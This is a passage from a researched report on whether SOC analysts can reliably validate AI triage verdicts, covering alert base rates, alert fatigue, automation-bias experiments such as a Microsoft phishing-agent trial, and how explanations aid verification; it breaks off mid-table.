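| Attacks per 100,000 events | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 10 | about 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The detector is equally good in every row. A vendor who tests a product on data where one event in ten is an attack can truthfully report 92% precision, but a customer may see 1% because attacks are much rarer in their data.

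Axelsson's paper acknowledges that its inputs are assumptions. It also predicts that if only a small share of alarms were real, the security officer would soon learn to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate each one. If that is right, reducing the number of alerts is not enough, because an analyst who gets ten alerts a day and sees no real attack among them for months will also learn to ignore them.

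### Measured volumes and neglected alerts

The best count of real attacks among alerts comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues matched 115 million network alerts against forensic reports from the center's SOC. The SOC had collected the alerts between 2018 and 2022, at 24,000 to 134,000 a day. About 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason.

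If all nine members of the SOC had read alerts for eight hours a day, they would have had between two and eleven seconds for each one. They did not try to read them all, and from 2020 a special router handled some alerts automatically, for instance by blocking an address. Only 11 attacks succeeded during the period, about one every five months, and reviewing the network alerts, however carefully, could not have revealed four of them.

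The data come from one research centre that deliberately opened parts of its network to outside scientists, so it attracted more scanning than a company behind a firewall would. The dataset also leaves out alerts from individual computers, so the SOC's true total was higher.

Elsewhere the reported volumes are often far lower. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security professionals for the AI vendor Prophet Security, reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation and a mean close to 1,000. Most of the variation probably comes from differences in what counts as an alert. The SOC behind *SherAgent* receives thousands of raw alerts daily, and hundreds still need a person after filtering and removal of duplicates. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations, notes that no standard benchmark exists. Comparing two SOCs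 requires knowing the stage at which each one counts its alerts.

The figures for uninvestigated alerts are even weaker. Crogl's respondents left 63% of alerts uninvestigated. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports the same percentage from a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 professionals, while Prophet's respondents put the share at 28%, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). Crogl, Vectra AI and Prophet all sell products meant to reduce the backlog. The SANS paper on AI collaboration cites the 2025 SOC survey as finding that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated and that two thirds of teams cannot keep up, but the published survey report contains neither figure.

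It seems safe to conclude that many SOCs leave a substantial share of alerts unread. How much harm this does is less certain, since some of those alerts are duplicates or known noise. Sixty percent of Prophet's respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. That figure relies on recollection and doesn't show how many other neglected alerts were harmless.

### Where "99% false positives" comes from

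Papers and product brochures often repeat that up to 99% of SOC alerts are false. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, for example, presents this as a research finding. The number appears in the title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study that surveyed 20 practitioners online and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. It comes from one interviewee, a lead analyst, who said 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them", and nobody counted the alarms or checked which were false.

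When the researchers asked analysts what they meant by "false positives", most turned out to be benign triggers. One SOC had a customer that sold a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table. Those words are also a database command that deletes data, so every sale triggered a database attack alert. The team couldn't switch the rule off, because a real attack would use the same words. Another common example was a rule that correctly found outdated versions of Java at companies that had decided to keep them.

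The 99% figure doesn't measure how often detection tools are wrong. This matters for human validation because better detection would not remove benign triggers, and a person or tool would still have to know what the customer sells to recognize them. The figure also isn't typical of the whole sample. One survey participant said that one in 100 investigated alerts was an actual threat, and another said 50 in 200.

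Practitioners also disagree about how much false positives matter. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 analysts and managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, and 15 said that false positives were not a major issue. They complained more often of poor visibility, meaning that they did not know which devices were on the network or how these connected. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% the year before.

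Part of the gap comes from the format of the questions, since Lemon's respondents could tick as many challenges as they liked, whereas Kokulu and colleagues asked open questions in conversation. Vocabulary also plays a part, because an analyst who thinks of benign triggers as noise rather than false positives may say that false positives are a minor problem while still spending the morning on benign triggers. The two complaints also overlap, because an analyst who can't tell whose device is making a connection can't quickly dismiss the alert about it.

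Another reason for the calm in 2019 is that all the interviewees manually tuned out false positives as they came up. One manager said the team could eliminate every false positive but would then miss some real attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that the exclusions teams add to detection rules accumulate and persist. An excluded event never becomes an alert, so neither an analyst nor an AI assistant reviews it.

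### Rare targets and long watches

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that comes from handling many alerts, most of them false or unimportant. Alahmadi and colleagues describe it as burnout followed by desensitisation. Their account, like most direct evidence from SOCs, comes from people describing their own work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, defines the decline as an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus the accuracy some hours later, but it cites only analysts' perceptions and practitioner reports as evidence that accuracy falls. Measurements come from laboratory research, which separates two effects.

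People miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated baggage X-rays for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one and 30% when one bag in 100 did, although the tools were no harder to see. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there".

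In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested whether people miss more malicious emails when such emails are rarer. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 20% of the emails for some participants and 5% or 1% for others. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer. Sawyer and Hancock call the consequence a prevalence paradox, in which a filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the ones that get through.

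The other effect is the vigilance decrement, in which people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s with a task modelled on radar duty, in which people watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour. In 2014 Sawyer, Victor Finomore and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated cyber-defence task, in which participants monitored network traffic for signs of hostile activity. Performance also depended on how rare the signals were and how fast events arrived.

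Neither experiment reproduces SOC work. Participants in the email experiment processed messages and did not investigate alerts with lookup tools. In vigilance tasks, signals appear and vanish on a schedule, while a ticket waits until somebody opens it and an analyst can take a break. The vigilance decrement probably matters most where an analyst clears a fast queue of near-identical items. The rare-target effect is harder to avoid, because attacks were far more common even in the 1% condition than in the Illinois alert stream, where about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a successful attack.

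### Correct warnings that nobody acted on

In 2013 attackers entered the network of the American retailer Target and installed software that stole customers' card data. Target had bought a detection system for $1.6 million some months earlier. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the company's SOC in Bangalore picked up the system's alarm and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could also have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off.

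Writers on alert fatigue often use the case, and Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm. Kokulu and colleagues more cautiously say that the reasons are unknown. One analyst did judge the alarm worth escalating, and the theft went ahead because Target had reserved the next step for a person, who did not take it.

The attack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), is better documented because the HSE's board commissioned an independent review from the accounting firm PwC. An employee opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March 2021. On 31 March the antivirus software on that computer detected two tools that ransomware groups commonly use, but it was set to monitor only, so it did not block them. The attackers reached the HSE's servers on 7 May. On 13 May the antivirus provider emailed the HSE's security team about unhandled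 threats on at least 16 systems, and the team asked for the servers to be restarted. The ransomware ran in the early hours of 14 May and disrupted hospitals across the country.

Fatigue does not obviously explain what happened at the HSE, because there was hardly any queue of alerts when the March warning came. PwC found that the HSE had no effective capability for investigating and responding to alerts across its systems. Still, the HSE had the same arrangement as Target, with software that could detect threats but was allowed only to report them. Under that arrangement, a person must approve any action, including a correct one.

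People can also look at a warning and still miss the attack. In March 2023, security software from SentinelOne began flagging the desktop application of 3CX, a maker of business phone systems. Customers asked on 3CX's forum whether this was a false positive, a sensible guess because the update was signed and came from a supplier they trusted. A week later, the security company CrowdStrike reported malicious activity from the application, and 3CX confirmed that attackers had tampered with it. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the case to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. An agent that weighed the supplier's reputation and the valid signature could well have made the same guess as the customers in less time.

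### Whether AI triage gives the time back

Among Prophet's respondents who already run AI in their SOC, 72% say it has cut investigation time by at least a quarter. For the seven-person team, cutting a quarter from the ten minutes spent on each alert raises the number examined from 336 to 448, or from 8% to 10% of the total. Larger savings would raise it further, but the survey doesn't distinguish between time saved because the tool fetched the evidence faster and time saved because the analyst stopped looking at it.

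The large gains come from using the tool to select which alerts a person sees. *CORTEX* (2025), which presents a multi-agent AI triage system, cites earlier systems that reduced workload considerably while missing few attacks. Suppose a tool processes 24,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% relate to attacks, and that it correctly flags 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It passes on about 242 alerts. The seven analysts now have almost 14 minutes for each, which is enough for a proper investigation. Only two or three of the 242 alerts relate to an attack.

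That relief depends on nobody reviewing the other 23,758. If the organisation also requires a person to approve each closure, the analysts are back to 24,000 decisions at eight seconds each. They would be looking for an error that occurs about once in a million alerts, or once every six weeks, when the tool wrongly dismisses an attack alert. Sawyer and Hancock's participants did badly even at a rate of one in a hundred. A better tool would make the reviewer's task harder still, because its errors would be rarer. Reviewers also tend to go along with a verdict already on the screen, and to check less carefully after months without an error.

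Real attacks are somewhat easier to catch than this calculation implies, because they tend to set off many alerts. In one break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, an attacker got in through a badly configured database and used the server to attack other machines, producing about 1,100 alerts. A tool that wrongly dismissed one alert would have had many more chances to detect the attack. But 1,069 of the alerts were the same type, and a tool that misclassifies one alert of that type may misclassify them all.

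A buyer can ask for the two measures that *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) uses together to evaluate AI triage: the share of alerts that still goes to analysts and the share of attack alerts that the tool dismisses. Either measure alone is easy to satisfy. For example, a tool that dismisses every alert leaves analysts no work. The paper also reports the share of dismissed alerts that are benign, but this figure is nearly useless when attacks are this rare, because at a base rate of 0.01% a tool that dismisses every alert scores 99.99%.

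Few SOCs seem equipped to notice when analysts approve recommendations without investigating them. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of respondents use AI but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. The rest mostly use it individually, without consistent checks on its output. The most common performance measure, reported by 70%, is still the number of incidents handled. Alahmadi and colleagues report that some SOCs also assess analysts by the tickets they close. By either measure, an analyst who approves 400 recommendations in a shift without opening a log scores higher than one who examines 40.

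Grouping related alerts before analysts review them is a less risky way to save time, because it reduces the number of decisions without closing any alerts. The 1,100 alerts from the database break-in would become one case. If the seven-person team could combine its 4,330 daily alerts into cases of ten, it would have nearly eight minutes for each case, close to the time a real investigation takes. But the analysts would then depend on the tool to group alerts correctly, and they would be likely to dismiss an attack alert grouped with nine harmless ones.

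## Whether analysts catch wrong recommendations

An analyst with fourteen minutes for an alert has time to examine the evidence, but the tool's verdict is already on the screen and may make checking seem unnecessary. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Psychologists first described it in aircraft cockpits, where they distinguished two errors. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a proposal to disable the wrong employee's account. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, for example by never looking for a forwarding rule that the assistant's summary did not mention.

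An analyst who approves a wrong benign verdict can make both errors at once, following bad advice and missing an attack that the tool failed to flag. Analysts are probably more likely to stop investigating after such a verdict than after no verdict at all, because it comes with an explanation, such as the accountant's supposed holiday.

Analysts can approve a wrong recommendation without automation bias. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output from the tool when the person could have found the error. If an analyst would have misjudged the alert without the tool, the tool did not cause the mistake. To separate these cases, an experiment needs a control group that judges the same material without the tool's advice.

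### What the cockpit studies found

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their NASA colleague Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator, as Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students steered with a joystick while watching a map and gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

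Of the 100 events in a session, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

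On average, these students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. They knew it made mistakes, and even overestimated how often, but that was not enough to make them check its output. SOCs often depend on warning analysts that a tool can be wrong. Banstola and colleagues, for instance, told analysts before they used the Companion to treat its output as decision support and not as an authoritative judgement.

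The aid still raised overall correct responses from 84 to 89 out of 100, because it gave good instructions for the other 88 events. A SOC that tracked only overall accuracy would see the improvement and miss the new errors.

Professional pilots did no better in a related study. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer gave a false engine fire warning. Researchers had reminded the pilots that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They knew the right procedure and did not follow it, so a SOC cannot use analysts' own answers to establish whether they check recommendations.

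Flying differs from alert triage in ways that probably made these errors more likely. The students had to control a joystick throughout, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody reacted. But an alert waits in the queue, and the analyst can stop to think. Evidence about SOCs has to come from people doing security work.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft who worked with an agent that classifies emails employees have reported as suspicious. Each analyst judged whether 25 real emails were malicious. For each email, analysts had a folder containing screenshots of the message and the pages it linked to, the underlying text, a list of web addresses and cleaned copies of any attachments. They could not return to an earlier answer.

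Bono divided them at random into three groups. The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation of it. Their queue began with the emails the agent had labelled malicious. The 59 in the "blind" group saw the emails in the same order as the "aware" group, but with no verdicts and no hint that an AI had sorted the queue.

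The agent had classified all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. To create a miss, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email and attached an explanation that suited a harmless one. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 received the explanation that the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono did the reverse to create a false alarm. Each queue contained one planted miss, one planted false alarm, and four attacks and 19 harmless emails that the agent had classified correctly. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and about 95% of its other verdicts were right.

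Pay depended on speed as well as accuracy. Analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. Bono multiplied each person's accuracy ranking by their speed ranking and paid the top tenth $85, while most people who made a good-faith effort received $35.

The table gives the share of emails that analysts judged wrongly.

| Email and agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group | Difference |
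|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% | 6 points fewer errors, not significant |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% | 21 points fewer errors |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged (planted) | 54% | 48% | 6 points more errors, not significant |
| Attack, wrongly cleared (planted) | 46% | 17% | 29 points more errors |

Analysts were much more likely to miss an attack if the agent had cleared it. About 26 of the 56 aware analysts (46%) missed the planted attack that the agent had cleared, compared with nine of the 52 controls. The aware group's miss rate was 12% for attacks the agent had correctly flagged. Bono drew both kinds of attack from the same small set, and the controls found them about equally easy.

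The same deference helped the analysts with harmless emails. The control group wrongly flagged 35% of the ordinary harmless messages, and seeing the agent's verdict reduced this to 14%. Each queue had 19 correct benign verdicts and one wrong one, so agreeing with them gained analysts about four points on average and lost them little more than one. Deferring was sensible under that pay scheme, but it may not be in a SOC, where one missed intrusion can do far more damage than four needless investigations.

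### Where the productivity gain came from

Bono calculated from the trial that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without it. This figure assumes that people review only the emails the agent flags, as in Microsoft's product, that the agent makes no mistakes, and that about 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in the original collection. At that rate, an unaided analyst has to open more than eight emails on average to find one attack, while every email a perfect agent flags is an attack.

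Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. If one email in five is malicious and the agent has 80% precision and 80% recall, the gain falls to 3.1 times, and the shorter queue still accounts for 83% of it.

When analysts had to judge all 25 emails, the agent saved them little time. The aware group took about 50 minutes and the control group about 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Aware analysts did, however, spend 53% longer than controls on each malicious email (2.8 minutes against 1.9). The published table labels these figures as seconds, but they match the totals only as minutes. A SOC that requires a person to approve every benign verdict should therefore not expect to find attacks six times as fast.

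### Checking an alert and still getting it wrong

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious. The extra time they spent on flagged emails supports this, as does the small difference between their errors and those of the control group. Yet 54% of the analysts accepted the planted false alarm.

Both findings can be true because rubber-stamping depends on how much the verdict influences the analyst, while catching an error also takes skill. The controls had no verdict to follow, yet 48% of them judged the same harmless emails to be malicious because the messages looked suspicious. An analyst who ignored the agent and studied the evidence therefore had roughly an even chance of being wrong. Many of these analysts would have rejected a wrong recommendation if they had been able to recognise it.

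By contrast, about 83% of controls recognised the wrongly cleared attacks unaided, but only 54% of the aware group did. Most analysts therefore had the necessary skill, so the aware group's lower rate is over-reliance in the strict sense. Telling analysts to think for themselves might recover much of that loss, but it would do little about the false alarms, where they seem to have been thinking for themselves already and needed better evidence or more knowledge of phishing.

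The small difference on false alarms is also less certain than "no more likely to miss" suggests. Each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the study compares 56 decisions with 52. With a standard margin of error, the data are consistent with anything from 13 percentage points fewer errors than the controls to 25 points more. This rules out wholesale rubber-stamping, but not a moderate bias. For the wrongly cleared attacks, the same calculation gives a difference of about 12 to 46 points, so there is a clear effect, but its size is uncertain.

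Bono uses the results to defend letting the agent close emails it judges benign without review, since analysts "are likely to agree with the agent anyway". The argument is partly persuasive, because reviewing those emails takes up most of the analysts' time. But more than half of the aware group caught the attack that the agent had cleared, and nobody would have caught it if the agent had closed the email automatically. Whether review is worth the time depends on how many attacks the agent clears, a number that Bono chose for this experiment.

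### How far the trial carries over

Microsoft built the agent, employs Bono and sells the product whose workflow the paper recommends. The paper still reports its least flattering result, with the p-value, and that result matters most for human validation. Microsoft's interest is more of a concern for the paper's interpretation, such as its emphasis on 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, than for the error rates.

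The planted misses were probably unlike real ones. The agent had recognised all these attacks before Bono reversed its verdicts, and most people in the control group recognised them too. An attack that deceives a good agent in daily use is likely to be subtler, so people would presumably miss more of them, with or without advice. Bono also made sure the false explanations contained no obvious contradictions, whereas real explanations might sometimes reveal the mistake, for example by citing a sender's address that is not the one in the email.

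The order of the queue may also have contributed to the 29-point gap. Aware analysts saw the flagged emails first, so the wrongly cleared attack was the only attack among the remaining 20 emails, while controls saw attacks throughout. Some aware analysts may have relaxed once attacks became rare. The blind group saw the emails in the same order but without the verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict. However, the published comparison of error rates covers only the aware and control groups.

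A session of under an hour also cannot reproduce months of working with a tool. Bono's analysts knew that one benign verdict in 20 was wrong, but such errors may be far rarer in a SOC. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If this holds for alert triage, analysts will catch a smaller share of a better agent's mistakes.

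### Other experiments with security tasks

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a CSIRO study, tested 58 people who were not security analysts. Thirty-four checked emails for phishing with help from Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, and 24 with a computing background looked for intrusions in network traffic records with help from GPT-4. Everyone also did part of the task alone. Participants switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one in three phishing cases and five intrusion cases, and from a wrong answer to the model's right one in 14 cases of each task.

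Those counts are weak evidence that over-reliance is uncommon, because the models gave few wrong answers to rely on. In the phishing task, only about a dozen of the 138 responses (9%) were incorrect. The study planted no errors, and each person judged only three emails or two traffic records with the model, far too few for a reliable rate.

In the study by Tariq and colleagues, participants were significantly more likely to take the phishing assistant's advice when it stated its verdict firmly. Some followed wrong answers that sounded confident and ignored correct ones that sounded hesitant. In pilot tests, the researchers had noticed that overly agreeable models tended to bias people's decisions, so they instructed both models to reach their own conclusions. A product without that instruction might repeat an analyst's first guess, which would look like independent confirmation.

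In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) ran two focus groups of master's students in Liechtenstein. Eleven students worked unaided and 10 could use any LLM. The aided group did better on most of the easy and medium tasks. On one harmless message, 88% of the aided group's answers were right, against 18% of the unaided group's. On a hard task, matching defences to types of attack, aided students often recommended redundancy (keeping spare systems) against stealthy intruders and unknown software flaws, although it offers little protection against either.

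Pekaric and colleagues link the poorer results on hard tasks to automation bias. The experiment cannot establish this, because the students may have misunderstood the material rather than deferred to a model. The two groups were also small, included no working analysts, and differed in age and in the spread of their scores on a psychological resilience test. It is still reasonable to draw hypotheses from the experiment, in particular that fluent advice does the most harm when the user knows too little to question it.

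A larger study appears more reassuring. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the AI vendor Dropzone AI randomly assigned 148 people with SOC and incident-response experience to investigate two alerts with or without Dropzone's tool. One alert concerned access to cloud storage and the other a series of failed logins. According to *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), 97% of the aided analysts reached the right conclusion on the storage alert, compared with 68% of the unaided analysts. On the login alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. The aided group was also 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other.

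Neither of the association's accounts mentions any wrong output from the tool. If Dropzone's conclusions were right on both alerts, an analyst who copied them would have scored as well as one who checked every step, and the experiment measured the value of good advice. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) infers from similar confidence ratings in the two groups that the improvement did not come from over-reliance. This does not follow, because people can be as confident in a copied answer as in one they worked out. Dropzone supported the project, though the association says the company had no influence on the content. Even an independent study would have needed to include some wrong verdicts to show whether analysts catch them.

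### Whether experts are safer on their own ground

Experiments of this kind may well exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These participants have no stake in the answer and earn more by working quickly. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks similar to their own work, and all four studies that found no such evidence were of this type.

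Bono's trial answers part of this objection. The participants were professionals, triaging phishing emails is normal SOC work, and they earned more for careful answers. But they were judging another company's mail for a single payment, and their mistakes would not expose colleagues to an attacker. They also had an incentive to hurry, though so do analysts whose SOC counts closed tickets.

Medicine offers better tests of experts, though the results disagree. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), 28 trained pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates beside the images. The rate of automation bias, meaning that a pathologist gave up a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI, was about 7%.

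That 7% is not directly comparable with the 46% in the phishing trial because the two figures have different denominators. The pathology rate is 38 cases out of all 560 assessments made with the AI, including those where the AI was right, while the 46% covers only attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. Calculated the same way as the pathology rate, the phishing figure is roughly 1%, because the wrong benign verdicts caused about 16 additional errors in 1,400 decisions. The pathology result therefore does not show that experts resist wrong advice better than Bono's analysts did.

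Rosbach and colleagues also had the pathologists assess half of the images under time pressure. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. They also relied more on the AI overall when pressed for time. More experienced pathologists relied on it less.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. These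 were experts doing the central task of their profession, so the weaker bias that Ziadeh and Knoche report is not a general rule.

The radiology figures compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so they do not show how much worse the readers did than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline. The article also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is hard to verify.

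There is strong reason to expect the bias in SOC work, because recommendations are harder to verify there. A pathologist or radiologist has the evidence and the advice side by side, but an analyst may have to query three systems to check one sentence in an assistant's summary. The pathologists had also made their own estimates before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst with a recommend-only tool usually sees the verdict before forming any opinion. Estimating a tumour from an image always requires care, while almost every SOC alert is harmless, so a quick answer is usually enough.

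Training might offset some of this. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the West Point military academy to identify targets, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They had studied military decision-making and the responsible use of AI, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the training made the difference. Under half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested and so done better than the whole class would have.

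Practitioners seem to take over-reliance seriously. In the interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, participants ranked it above hallucinations as a concern, and one described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The study proposes an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM. Such an experiment, with planted errors and evidence spread over several systems, would give much better evidence of whether analysts catch wrong recommendations than further studies of doctors would.

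### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a tool too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies how language models use security software, distinguishes misuse of automation, meaning over-reliance, from disuse, which false alarms often cause. Kahn and colleagues call the rejection of automated recommendations in favour of one's own judgement algorithm aversion. People sometimes do this even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Their example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

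People in the experiments rejected plenty of good advice. In Bono's trial, aware analysts overruled the agent on 12% of the attacks that it had correctly flagged, although the controls, who saw no verdict from the agent, missed 18%. Tariq and colleagues counted 14 cases in which a participant kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, and eight in which someone adopted a wrong one. But participants had many more chances to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice, so the counts do not show that people are generally too sceptical.

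Doctors may leave even more help unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to an LLM and some with only conventional resources. Median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with the LLM and 74% without it. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have dismissed good answers, while others may never have asked the right question. A SOC assistant that gives a verdict on every ticket would avoid only the second problem.

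Because attacks are rare, SOC analysts are prone to both errors, each with a different kind of verdict. Most alerts that a triage tool flags as malicious are still harmless, so analysts can come to dismiss a correct malicious verdict. Benign verdicts are almost always right, so analysts learn to approve them. Either habit can let an attack through, and general advice to trust the tool more or less would correct one habit while strengthening the other.

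Some field evidence fits this pattern, although it is thin. During the university deployment, Banstola and colleagues recorded seven disagreements between the Companion and the analyst. In all seven, the Companion had labelled the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. In one, the analyst caught a clear error by the tool, and the other six were judgement calls. These analysts had enough experience to satisfy their managers and used the Companion by choice, so they were probably better placed than most to challenge it. Even so, they never overturned a benign verdict. Either the Companion labelled no real attacks as benign during those months, or nobody noticed when it did.

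## What the analyst is shown and whether it can be checked

What the tool shows beside a wrong recommendation partly determines whether anyone notices the error. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes an alert that an early version of the university's Companion investigated. A detection rule had matched traffic from an outside address to a university web server and reported a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web request. The Companion classified the alert as malicious and recommended isolating the server and blocking the address, citing the rule match and detections listed by VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security companies. The analyst then told the Companion to look at the traffic itself. The request was for a picture whose file name contained "Reverse(1)", which resembles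 a database function, and the Companion changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

Its first report contained a claim (the alert was malicious) and an explanation (the rule matched and VirusTotal had detections). Both statements in the explanation were true but the verdict was wrong, so nobody could have found the error by reading the explanation more carefully. The recorded request, unlike the explanation, was evidence from the original source.

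### Why more text from the tool is not a check

An explanation in this sense is detail that the model writes to support its answer, so every sentence in it is another claim to check. If the assistant writes that the accountant is travelling and that the mailbox has no new rules, a doubtful analyst has to find the booking and search the mailbox, which repeats the investigation. Banstola and colleagues point out that automation has no purpose if verifying the result takes more effort than working the ticket by hand. The analyst could check the travel claim in seconds by reading a copy of the booking, provided that ordinary software fetched the copy and the model could not have altered it.

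*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) turns this into a general theory that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the recommendation. The main example is a maze. Finding out whether a route exists can mean exploring every dead end, but if the software highlights a route, a person can quickly trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, the explanations did not allow verification, often because they only listed the features that had most influenced the prediction. People with explained advice outperformed both the AI alone and people alone in only three of those 24 tasks, and in those three, so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. In the other five tasks, the explanations did allow verification, and people with explained advice outperformed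 both every time. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification, and none of the tasks was alert triage.

The maze also illustrates why benign verdicts are difficult to check. One highlighted line can prove that a route exists, but not that there is none. Similarly, a screenshot of a rule forwarding the accountant's mail to an unknown address is strong evidence of theft, but a screenshot of an empty search result shows only that one search found nothing. To check a benign verdict, the analyst needs to know which sources the tool searched, over what period, and which it did not search.

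Some benign verdicts are easier to check because the tool has found a harmless cause that accounts for the whole alert. The picture's file name, for example, explained everything that had made the request suspicious. Many alerts have no such explanation, and the analyst must then judge whether the tool searched widely enough.

### Links that few people open

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how explanations and sources affect people who receive a wrong answer. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw prepared answers from a fictional assistant, which varied in whether they were right, whether they had an explanation, and whether they had three links to sources.

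| What came with the answer | Participants who agreed with a right answer | Participants who agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
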